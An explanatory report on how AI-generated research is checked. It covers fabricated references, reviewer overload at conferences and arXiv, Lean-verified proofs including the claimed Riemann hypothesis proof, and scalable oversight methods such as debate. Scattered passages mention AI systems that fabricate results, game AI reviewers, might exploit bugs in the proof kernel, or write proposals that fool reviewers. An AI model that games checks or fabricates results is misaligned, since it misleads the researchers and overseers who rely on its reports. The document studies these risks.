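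Individual successes are weak evidence of typical quality, because developers can choose which papers to submit. *FARS* (2026) gives a better measure, reporting 282 expert reviews of 140 papers by its system. The average rating was 3.23 out of 10, and 16 papers (11.4%) scored at least 6. The system wrote about ten papers a day, so giving each one two expert reviews would require about 20 reviews a day.

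Newer systems get much better ratings, though mostly from AI reviewers. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI researcher of the same name on 107 problems from recent leading papers, and it beat the best human-designed method on 86. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that rates papers, gave ScientistTwo's papers an average of 5.7 out of 10. That was above the average for papers accepted at two leading conferences, and far above the 2.29 it gave AI Scientist papers. But ScientistTwo revises its papers in response to simulated peer review, so part of the gain may come from features that AI reviewers happen to reward. *FARS* reports that human experts were much stricter than the Stanford reviewer.

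None of these ratings measures whether the papers' findings are true. A few studies have looked for errors more directly.

### Fabricated citations

Language models sometimes invent references to papers that don't exist, and this is the easiest fault to count. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references for *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. The references came from 2.5 million papers, mostly preprints, which researchers post online before peer review. They searched several databases for each cited title. Some real references never match because of formatting errors or obscure sources, so they used the failure rate from before language models became popular as a baseline and attributed the increase since then to AI.

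| Collection | Contents | Fabricated share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Published, peer-reviewed papers | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Extending the trend to the end of the year gives 146,932 fabricated references in these collections for 2025. AI is very likely the main cause, because manuscripts with more signs of AI writing also had more fabricated references. Most of the affected papers had only a few, so the problem extends beyond a small number of worthless papers.

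Existing checks catch few fabricated references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of fabricated references found in accepted ones, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of all fabricated references got through. When they traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. *Dead Science Walking* cites a similar result from the AI-detection company GPTZero, which found 100 fabricated references in 51 papers that the NeurIPS machine-learning conference had accepted.

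A fabricated reference is a sign of carelessness, though the paper's main finding may still be true. Authors who didn't check their references may not have checked their analysis either, but Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether papers with fabricated references were more often wrong.

Fabricated references may not remain useful even as a sign of carelessness. Nam and colleagues found none among the 1,814 references in ScientistTwo's papers, where about seven would be expected at the arXiv rate. An AI researcher can easily look up every reference before it finishes a paper. Once most systems do this, readers won't be able to judge from clean references how carefully anyone ran the experiments.

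### Audits of experiments and ideas

A reviewer has to look at the code and data to find out whether a paper describes what the system really did. Kong and colleagues note that AI-written code can run without errors while carrying out the wrong algorithm, and that even leading language models still fabricate results. A reviewer who reads only the manuscript may miss both problems. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compared the Stanford reviewer's ratings with reviews that also covered the code and data. It concluded that the Stanford ratings can't be trusted by themselves, and that AI researchers aren't held back by a shortage of computing power.

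Nam and colleagues got better results when they audited their own system. They reran the code to confirm every reported number, looked for ways the system might have cheated, and compared the written methods with the code. They report that the papers passed every check, though an audit by a system's developers is weaker evidence than one by outsiders.

Such audits come closer to measuring false findings than counts of bad references do, because a made-up number is a false claim about what happened. But a number that anyone can reproduce may still mislead. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and an AI researcher tries 20 versions of it on the same test and reports the best. That version will probably beat the old method by luck. Running the code again will give the same result, so only a test on new data would expose the error.

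Kong and colleagues report that AI-generated ideas often look weaker once somebody has carried them out. In a 2025 experiment by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang, 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea from either a human expert or an AI system. Reviewers who didn't know the source then rated the results. Compared with ratings given before the ideas were carried out, scores for the AI ideas fell further than those for the human ideas on every measure.

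This loss of quality doesn't show that the papers' findings were false, but it suggests that people who judge AI proposals by reading them will overestimate how many would work, and so overestimate the prior odds. Revision may not help much with a poor idea. In four of the papers that the *AppliedScientist* system revised, it fixed 21 of 28 weaknesses in execution but only one of six in the ideas.

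In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked researchers to judge AI hypotheses about their own work. The invitations covered 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. For each paper, language models received the background and the puzzle, but not the authors' answer, and proposed their own hypotheses. More than 5,000 authors gave usable ratings of how new, feasible and likely to be true these hypotheses were.

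The authors were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own and those they thought likely to be true. The ratings were lowest in the social sciences. Human authors predicted no effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors predicted no effect, none of the models did.

The survey measures expert opinion about untested ideas, so it doesn't count false findings or careless errors. The authors rated only AI hypotheses, so the ratings can't show whether human ones are more likely to be true. The lack of negative predictions is still a concern, because fields correct false findings partly through researchers who suspect an effect isn't there and test for it. These models would seldom suggest such tests.

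### When polish stops being evidence

Readers have always judged papers partly by how they look. Clear writing, good graphs and a full set of comparisons used to take skill and time, and people who could produce them were more likely to have done sound work. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that these features stop being a sign of sound work once AI can make almost any claim look convincing.

Their argument rests on the likelihood ratio, which is another name for the Bayes factor. Applied to a result that looks convincing, it gives

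**odds that it is genuine = odds beforehand × (share of genuine results that look convincing / share of spurious results that look convincing)**

Their example comes from research on reconstructing what people see from recordings of their brain activity. A genuine reconstruction contains information from the brain, but a spurious one may look just as realistic because the AI image generator fills in plausible details by itself. If 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones look convincing, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or 1.06. If 10% of all reconstructions are genuine, a convincing one has a 10.5% chance of being genuine. If only 20% of the spurious ones looked convincing, the chance would be 35%.

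A harder test can make passing strong evidence again. Suppose a reconstruction has to be good enough to identify the right picture among 100 candidates. If genuine reconstructions pass 90% of the time and spurious ones pass by luck 1% of the time, a genuine reconstruction is 90 times as likely to pass as a spurious one. A reconstruction that passes then has a 91% chance of being genuine.

Better prose or sharper graphs can't replace such a test. All of a study's information about the world comes from its original data, and later editing can lose some of it but can't add to it. An AI grader that sees only the finished paper can't add to it either.

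Choosing the best of many outputs weakens the evidence further. If a spurious output looks convincing only 2% of the time, a convincing output from a single attempt is strong evidence of a real finding, with a likelihood ratio of about 45. If someone generates 20 spurious outputs, there is a 33% chance that at least one looks convincing, and the ratio falls to about 3.

Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore want researchers to measure how often their whole procedure, including the choice of what to report, gives convincing results when there is nothing to find. Gihawi and colleagues ran a similar test in the cancer microbe case. They ran the original code on samples with no microbial counts, and it still appeared to identify tumours.

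Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that developers must train AI systems against checks that depend on the truth for convincing results to be true more often as the systems improve. They say a system can learn to satisfy any check that depends on appearance alone. They accept that their warning applies less where independent checks are easy, as with proofs that a computer can verify.

The 95% and 90% figures are illustrative, and nobody has shown that the ratio for research papers is that close to 1. Expert reviewers gave most FARS papers low ratings, and arXiv's moderators rejected a disproportionate share of manuscripts with fabricated references, so human readers can still tell some weak papers from better ones. But neither fact shows how well they can tell true findings from false ones.

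### Pressure on conferences and preprint servers

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that the committee overseeing reviews tripled to 28,000 people. AAAI therefore had more reviewers per paper than before, but no field can triple its supply of experienced researchers in a year. After AAAI removed submissions that broke its rules, the remaining 22,977 papers needed at least two human reviews each, or about 46,000 in total. AAAI also added one AI review per paper and produced all of these in less than a day.

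AI writes some of the peer reviews that people are supposed to write. Pangram Labs, a company that makes AI-detection software, estimated that 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) were written entirely by AI. Detection software makes mistakes, so the figure is approximate. If it is roughly right, people checked the papers much less than the number of reviews suggests.

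Preprint servers check papers only lightly, but they are struggling too. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. These submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. From 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. Avasthi (2026) adds that nobody can have more than three submissions in progress and rejected papers count towards the limit.

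Boboris says there was once a practical limit on how fast people could write papers, so volunteer moderators only had to restrain a few unusually prolific authors. AI has removed that limit, and the new rule is a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, says a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up a disproportionate amount of moderators' time.

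Avasthi objects that a rule aimed at those authors shouldn't apply to everyone. A laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work has to hold one back, while a paper mill can rotate the people who submit its papers. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to rotate submitters too, since the limit applies only to the submitter. Avasthi would prefer automated checks, with faster treatment for papers that link their claims to data and code.

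Avasthi also worries that the limit will discourage people from sharing small or negative results. That seems a serious drawback. In the model by Nissen and colleagues, false claims become accepted as facts when too few negative results reach readers, and authors limited to two submissions a month may well save both for positive findings.

*What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* (Hahnel, 2026) gives a reason to welcome more papers. If 1,000 papers contain 100 useful contributions and 100,000 contain 1,000, the useful share has fallen from 10% to 1%, but there are ten times as many useful contributions. They are also harder to find, because someone who can read only 1,000 papers, chosen at random, would find about 10 useful ones in the larger collection, compared with 100 in the smaller. Hahnel thinks the strongest objection to unlimited publishing is that authors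 get the benefit of making claims while other people do most of the work of assessing them.

The limit did not stop the growth at first. In October arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was only 4% more than in September. Hahnel notes that monthly submissions had first passed 32,000 in June, so growth may have slowed, but one month of data is too little to tell whether the limit was responsible.

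### When AI systems cite one another

*Dead Science Walking* warns that several AI systems could draw on the same biased literature, reach the same false conclusion, and then cite each other as if they had worked independently. It calls a related problem "replication laundering", in which a claim looks confirmed because another AI system has repeated it. In both cases, readers would see several supporting papers even though nobody had run a new experiment.

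Researchers don't appear to have observed this whole process yet. *Dead Science Walking* acknowledges that it has no direct evidence of replication laundering, only reasons to expect it. There is evidence for some of the steps. Fabricated references reach published papers, where other AI systems can find them. AI systems can also miss warnings about bad papers. In one test with an older model, ChatGPT assessed 217 papers that journals had retracted or that had raised other concerns, and none of its 6,510 assessments mentioned the problems.

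Simpler software can do much the same thing. In the protein databases, copies of a wrong label made it look well supported. Similar cases among research papers would be hard to detect. Zhao and colleagues, for example, counted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited the same title. This avoids false alarms about obscure works, but it would also accept a fabricated reference that several papers had copied.

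*Dead Science Walking* suggests that developers disclose which literature their systems use and whether AI-written papers can enter it. In its example disclosure, the system can't search its own earlier reports until a person has audited them.

### A new enzyme system with an unknown function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its AI model, Claude, had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, a bacterial antiviral defence that researchers have adapted to edit genes. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026), the new system's function was still unknown in early October.

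There was also a dispute about who had found it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, but thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic said it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team couldn't see them, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). The two groups' agreement is good evidence that the system is real if they worked independently, but weaker evidence if one influenced the other.

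A database search can find genes that resemble those of known enzymes, but resemblance doesn't establish what the new enzymes do. The Nipah virus protein closely resembled a group of enzymes but wasn't one of them. Researchers have to make the proteins and test them to learn their function. This is slow and often fails, as Rembeza and Engqvist found with a much better-known class of enzymes.

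## AI-written mathematical proofs that a computer can check

Reading a mathematical proof carefully can take months, and in 2026 AI systems began producing proofs much faster than anyone could read them. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). AI systems also wrote many of the proofs in a form that a computer can check, so part of the checking kept up with the output.

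### How Lean checks a proof

Most of these proofs use Lean, a programming language for mathematics that dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). In a formal proof, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, every step goes back to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are so many steps that people leave the checking to software:

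1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean, usually with definitions from Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that experts review.
2. A person or an AI system writes the proof as code.
3. Lean turns the code into a long series of elementary steps.
4. A small program called the kernel tests every step. A step passes only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.

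The theorem holds even if whoever wrote the proof is careless or dishonest, as long as the kernel works and the statement is the right one.

A proof's length matters much less when a kernel checks it than when people do. If a written proof has 10,000 steps, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error that referees miss, the chance of at least one such error is 63%. The kernel applies the same rules to every step, so a false proof can pass only by exploiting a bug in the kernel. Lean has had a bug of this kind, and an AI system that developers train to get proofs accepted might look for another. People therefore also run independently written kernels, so that a false proof would have to get past all of them.

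Lean also removes the problem of selective reporting. If an AI system makes thousands of attempts at a Lean proof and reports only the one that passes, the result is no more likely to be false than if its first attempt had passed, because a false statement has no valid proof.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood exceptions. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

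Eight days earlier Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had listed four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof, on the blog Xena, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four the day after the release and certified the proof as correct:

- **Is the formal statement right?** It was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
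- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched.
- **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel and several independent checkers accepted it. Two of the checkers come with their own formal proof that they can't accept a false one, assuming that standard set theory is sound.

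Running the checks took little time. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one independent kernel needed 28 minutes on 80 processor threads and another needed just over three minutes on 64. A third kernel exceeded its step limit on five of the 175,187 files, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran separate checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that these also finished without errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It passed Rubinstein's checks with six kernels the next day. The short version rewrites the same argument, so it isn't an independent replication, but a valid formal proof doesn't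 need one.

### What people still had to examine

A kernel can't check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is short enough to put in words. If the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is not 1 or a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) described a formal statement in Mathlib well before the proof existed, so nobody could have written that statement to suit the proof.

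Readers also have to know how the terms in the statement are defined. If the 17 million lines had redefined the zeta function, a theorem called "Riemann hypothesis" could have been trivial. To rule this out, the comparison tools started from a separate file that used only Mathlib's definitions.

Lean lets anyone add an axiom, and one that asserted the Riemann hypothesis would give a one-line proof of it. Lean also has a keyword, "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof so that the rest of the code compiles. Sutherland and Rubinstein both found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, which mathematicians ordinarily take for granted. One of them is a version of the axiom of choice.

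Alpöge's release also proved the generalised hypothesis, which covers relatives of the zeta function called Dirichlet L-functions. People had more to examine here because the release supplied its own statements. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines them clause by clause. Two of the statements use a strict inequality that excludes genuine zeros whose real part is 0, and they would be false if the inequality also allowed 0.

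A mistake that makes a formal statement false is fairly safe, because a false statement has no proof. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any attempted proof of it. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. For example, adding a condition that no zero of the zeta function could satisfy would make the Riemann hypothesis easy to prove, and the kernel would accept the proof.

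### Checking the "enormous theorem"

Finite simple groups are the building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetries such as the 24 rotations of a cube. The theorem that lists them all has a proof of roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math describes how it produced a complete version of the proof in Lean in 24 days. Its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote about 43.1 million lines.

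The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. The most notable concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, calls a key theorem in the classification. Its published proof was wrong, but the theorem is true, and Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that they proved it another way.

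A large human-written literature contained a faulty proof of an important step, yet its main conclusion survived, which is a much better outcome than the candidate-gene studies had. This is possibly because a false theorem tends to contradict other theorems eventually, while a false link between a gene and depression contradicts very little. But this is a single case, and mathematicians had given the classification far more attention than most theorems get.

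The work left to people after machine checking was harder here than for the Riemann hypothesis, because Mathlib lacked many of the definitions. Lean users had proposed a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, without a proof. The last two rows of the table use Buzzard's counts.

| Result | Lines of Lean in the proof | What people must read to understand the statement |
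|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis and its generalisation | 17 million | About 20 lines, plus definitions in Mathlib |
| Finite simple groups | 43.1 million | About 5,600 lines of definitions |
| Hodge conjecture | No proof | More than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib |

In November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups in the classification. He thought Axiom's proof was the best evidence that the statement was right. The proof is good evidence against mistakes such as a definition that describes the wrong group, because the real group would then probably be missing from the list and the theorem would be false. It is weaker evidence against a definition so loose that it lets in groups it shouldn't.

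### Proofs in ordinary language

OpenAI supplied complete formal proofs for less than half of its October results (42%, according to Leech and colleagues). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost of that computing at $100 to $1,000.

By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider repairs on this scale normal for research mathematics. These 17 proofs are about 2% of the papers, but experts could not read most of the papers closely in four days, so the real number of faulty proofs is probably higher. None of the three withdrawn papers had a Lean version, and Buzzard attributes the withdrawals to a sign error.

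The number of attempts also matters for proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems. Suppose it solved 350 and wrote a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of the other 3,650. Then about 37 of the 387 reported solutions, or nearly 10%, would be wrong. These assumed figures are illustrative, but they show how a low error rate per attempt can lead to a much higher error rate among the results a company chooses to release.

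Some of the results also depend on others. One paper answers a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, about whether any algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions. Its 62-page proof uses two other new results from the same release, which nobody had confirmed by 10 October. If each of the three arguments independently had a 95% chance of being right, the whole proof would have about an 86% chance of being right.

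The Lean code that comes with a paper doesn't always prove the paper's main theorem. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, and OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise.

Even when the formal theorem is the right one, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0 instead of 1. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the correct factors instead, and Lean's kernel accepted the result. A reader who knew only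 that the proof had passed might have trusted the faulty written version.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five and so proves something weaker. They say that the Lean proof can't confirm the paper's individual arguments, but not that the paper is wrong. They also prove that translating ordinary mathematical language faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result is about all possible texts, though, and people can still compare a particular paper with its Lean version.

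### Who pays for the checking

Readers do most of the work of checking a written proof. In November the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to Torres, another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models.

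With a formal proof, the author does most of the work by writing every step in Lean. Others mainly need a computer to check it, though it may have to be a powerful one. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, so the company lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Running the check still takes far less effort than having experts read millions of lines.

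AI has also made formal proofs much easier to write. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Journals could therefore reasonably ask anyone who submits mass-produced proofs to supply a Lean version, at least in areas where Mathlib has the necessary definitions. Authors would then do more of the checking work, which Hahnel noted usually falls on other people.

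### What a valid proof leaves open

People can be certain that a theorem is true without understanding why. Rubinstein used three AI systems to write a 265-page draft guide to the proof, and posted it two days after Alpöge's release. The guide reduced the Riemann hypothesis to 13 other hypotheses but didn't fully prove any of them, and took other parts from the Lean code. The mathematician Terence Tao ranked the Riemann proof as the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results from 20 November. Understanding a proof matters in practice because mathematicians use its ideas to solve other problems.

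A kernel also can't check where the ideas in a proof came from, or whether the paper credits the people who had them. OpenAI has promised better citations in future releases.

A kernel also can't check whether a theorem is important. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI's results included 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems had produced that ranking. If companies competed on the number of theorems they proved, they could produce large numbers of valid results that nobody wanted. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort to formalise mathematics, but warn that doing it as fast as possible would probably cause "lasting damage".

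### Why most empirical claims have no equivalent of Lean

A formal proof contains everything a computer needs to check its theorem. The evidence for an empirical claim comes from outside the paper and depends on samples, instruments and people's decisions about what to record. A program can check that a p-value follows from a table of data, but not whether the table is accurate or how many other analyses the researchers tried.

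In the study of cancer microbes, for example, a formal check could have confirmed that the software matched DNA fragments to the database as intended. The matches would still have been wrong, because the supposedly bacterial genomes contained human DNA, and finding that error required someone to question the data.

Empirical claims are also harder to state formally. Mathematicians agree on what the zeta function is, but Border and colleagues used eight measures of depression, and no definition in a library could settle which one a claim about depression should refer to. Even with an agreed definition, the evidence would only make the claim more or less probable, and new data could change that probability.

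Formal methods could still help with the parts of empirical research that are mathematics or programming. If someone had written down formally what Smaldino and McElreath's simulation was supposed to do, a computer could have caught the mistake that Kohrt and colleagues found in it. That check couldn't have shown whether real laboratories behave like the simulated ones.

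## Using AI systems to check AI research

A computer can check every step of a formal proof, but most research claims rest on evidence that requires judgement. If AI systems produce claims faster than people can judge them, other AI systems could do some of the judging. The AI reviews at the AAAI conference showed that these systems are fast enough. It is harder to establish how strongly a favourable AI review indicates that a finding is true.

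Scalable oversight refers to methods that let people judge AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult for them to check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment in which people discussed difficult questions with an unreliable AI assistant. They did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than people without it.

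### Four ways to check one claim

Suppose an AI researcher analyses the US health survey NHANES and reports that low vitamin D makes people more likely to become depressed.

People could split the problem into smaller checks. One checker could rerun the code, another could ask why the analysis left out certain survey years, and another could find out how many other analyses the system tried. Someone also has to ask whether poverty or poor diet could explain the link. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains a well-known version of this approach called iterated amplification, which combines answers to easier questions into a training signal for a harder one. Splitting helps most when the parts have clear answers. Rerunning the code gives a clear answer, but deciding what else could explain the link is nearly as hard as judging the original claim.

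An AI critic would read the whole paper and look for its most serious flaw. It might suggest adjusting for diet quality and access to food, which made the link disappear in the more careful NHANES study. A person could then learn a lot by running one extra analysis. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) proposes that any AI agent used to produce such an analysis should also have to try to refute it, and that a result should count as incomplete without the agent's best attempt to do so.

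In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems debate a question while a person or a weaker AI system decides which is right. For example, one debater would argue that low vitamin D causes depression, and the other that it doesn't. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

Finally, several weak checkers could each assess the claim and vote. If each is right more often than not, and they make different mistakes, the majority will be right more often than a typical checker.

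### Is checking easier than producing?

In 2022, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, set out a plan for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The plan depends on people being able to evaluate research they couldn't have produced. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022) describes its three parts: training AI systems on human feedback, using AI to help people evaluate AI work, and having AI do alignment research. *A minimal viable product for alignment* describes the aim of the third part as a system that helps develop better alignment techniques, rather than a complete solution. In a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argued that academic research in general, including alignment research, is easier to evaluate than to produce.

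Checking work is often easier than producing it. Anyone can confirm that a key opens a lock, though few people could make the key. But John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that this doesn't hold when nobody knows what to look for. For example, researchers could confirm fairly easily that the cancer microbe data contained human DNA once they suspected it, but it took about three years for anyone to publish a correction.

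A comment under *A minimal viable product for alignment* argues that training an AI system to write proposals that human reviewers like also rewards proposals that fool the reviewers. Someone replied that if proposals were no easier to evaluate than to produce, people would struggle to recognise good human proposals too. That is a fair point, but reviewers may be better at judging proposals from people who are trying to solve the problem than from a system trained to get the highest score.

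Experiments suggest that AI systems can be better at solving problems than at finding mistakes. *Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha et al., 2025) tested whether AI agents could create inputs that made incorrect programs fail. Human experts had done this for every program. The best agents did it for fewer than 9%, although one model's ratings implied that it could solve up to 48% of the programming problems from scratch. Those models are now old, but *The Self-Verification Cliff* (Jain, 2026) found a similar gap when models attempted 86 competition mathematics problems eight times each. The eight attempts included a correct answer far more often than the model could identify it, and the gap was wider for more capable models.

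Confirming an error that someone has already pointed out seems much easier than finding one. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, asked a model to judge research-level mathematical proofs, either as a whole or one suspected error at a time. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.68 at telling correct proofs from incorrect ones and 0.90 at telling real errors from mistaken suspicions. Leike seems right about confirming errors and Wentworth about finding them.

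### Claims with no known right answer

Much depends on the kind of claim. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate them:

- In "number go up" research, people check whether a measured score improved.
- In normal science, experiments or mathematics limit which ideas can survive.
- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people mostly have to think and argue, and they don't get to see the answer afterwards.

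Some claims about alignment are normal science. For example, a 2025 experiment found that training language models to write insecure code made them misbehave in other ways. Another team can test this by repeating the training, so Leike's argument works reasonably well here.

Other alignment claims are conceptual. Suppose an AI researcher concludes that because a new model behaves well in tests, it will also behave well when it could cause serious harm. Nobody can safely test this by giving the model a chance to cause that harm. Experts also disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so their approval is weaker evidence than it would be in physics. Carlsmith thinks evaluation is most likely to fail for claims like this. Wentworth's objection is also strongest for these claims.

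Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic, because AI systems could do a lot of experimental research on oversight. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data and see whether physicists from other fields could use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and measure how many of the mistakes people catch with AI help. But these experiments need questions with known answers, so people would have to trust that a method that worked on those questions would also work on questions without known answers.

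In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more worried, even about AI systems that aren't trying to sabotage the research. They argue that training on human approval removes only the errors people notice. AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers wouldn't expect from a person. For instance, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test that it is being checked for deception.

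In most fields, later research eventually exposes a bad result. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error.

Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that splitting the problem into parts is enough, because someone still has to judge how relevant each experiment is and combine the answers. Ten papers might each suggest that a model is safe while relying on the same assumption about how models behave. If that assumption is wrong, all ten could be wrong. They think existing oversight methods, including debate, offer no good way to handle this.

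### What a second reviewer adds

Shared mistakes matter for ordinary claims too. Suppose AI systems produce 1,000 claims, of which 200 are true, and a reviewer passes 90% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. The reviewer passes 180 true claims and 160 false ones, so 53% of the passed claims are true.

A second reviewer then checks the 340 claims that passed. If this reviewer has the same error rates as the first but makes independent mistakes, it passes 162 of the true claims and 32 of the false ones, which raises the share of true claims to 84%. If it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, all 340 claims pass again and the share stays at 53%.

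The result also depends on how many of the claims were true before review. If only 50 of the 1,000 were true, 19% of the claims that passed one review would be true, as would 52% of those that passed two independent reviews. A system that produces many more claims by trying less likely ideas therefore needs better checking to keep the accepted claims as reliable.

Making one reviewer stricter can help as much as adding a second. If a reviewer passed only 30% of true claims but just 2% of false ones, 79% of the passed claims would be true. The reviewer would also reject 140 of the 200 true claims. That would be a serious waste if each claim had taken years of laboratory work, but it might be acceptable if an AI system can easily produce more.

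### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

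Some of this agreement isn't surprising, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, for people as well as models. But models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A research group that uses one leading model to check another may therefore get a less independent check than it expects. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers to grade other models. This overrated models less accurate than the grading model, because their wrong answers were marked correct whenever the grading model had made the same mistake.

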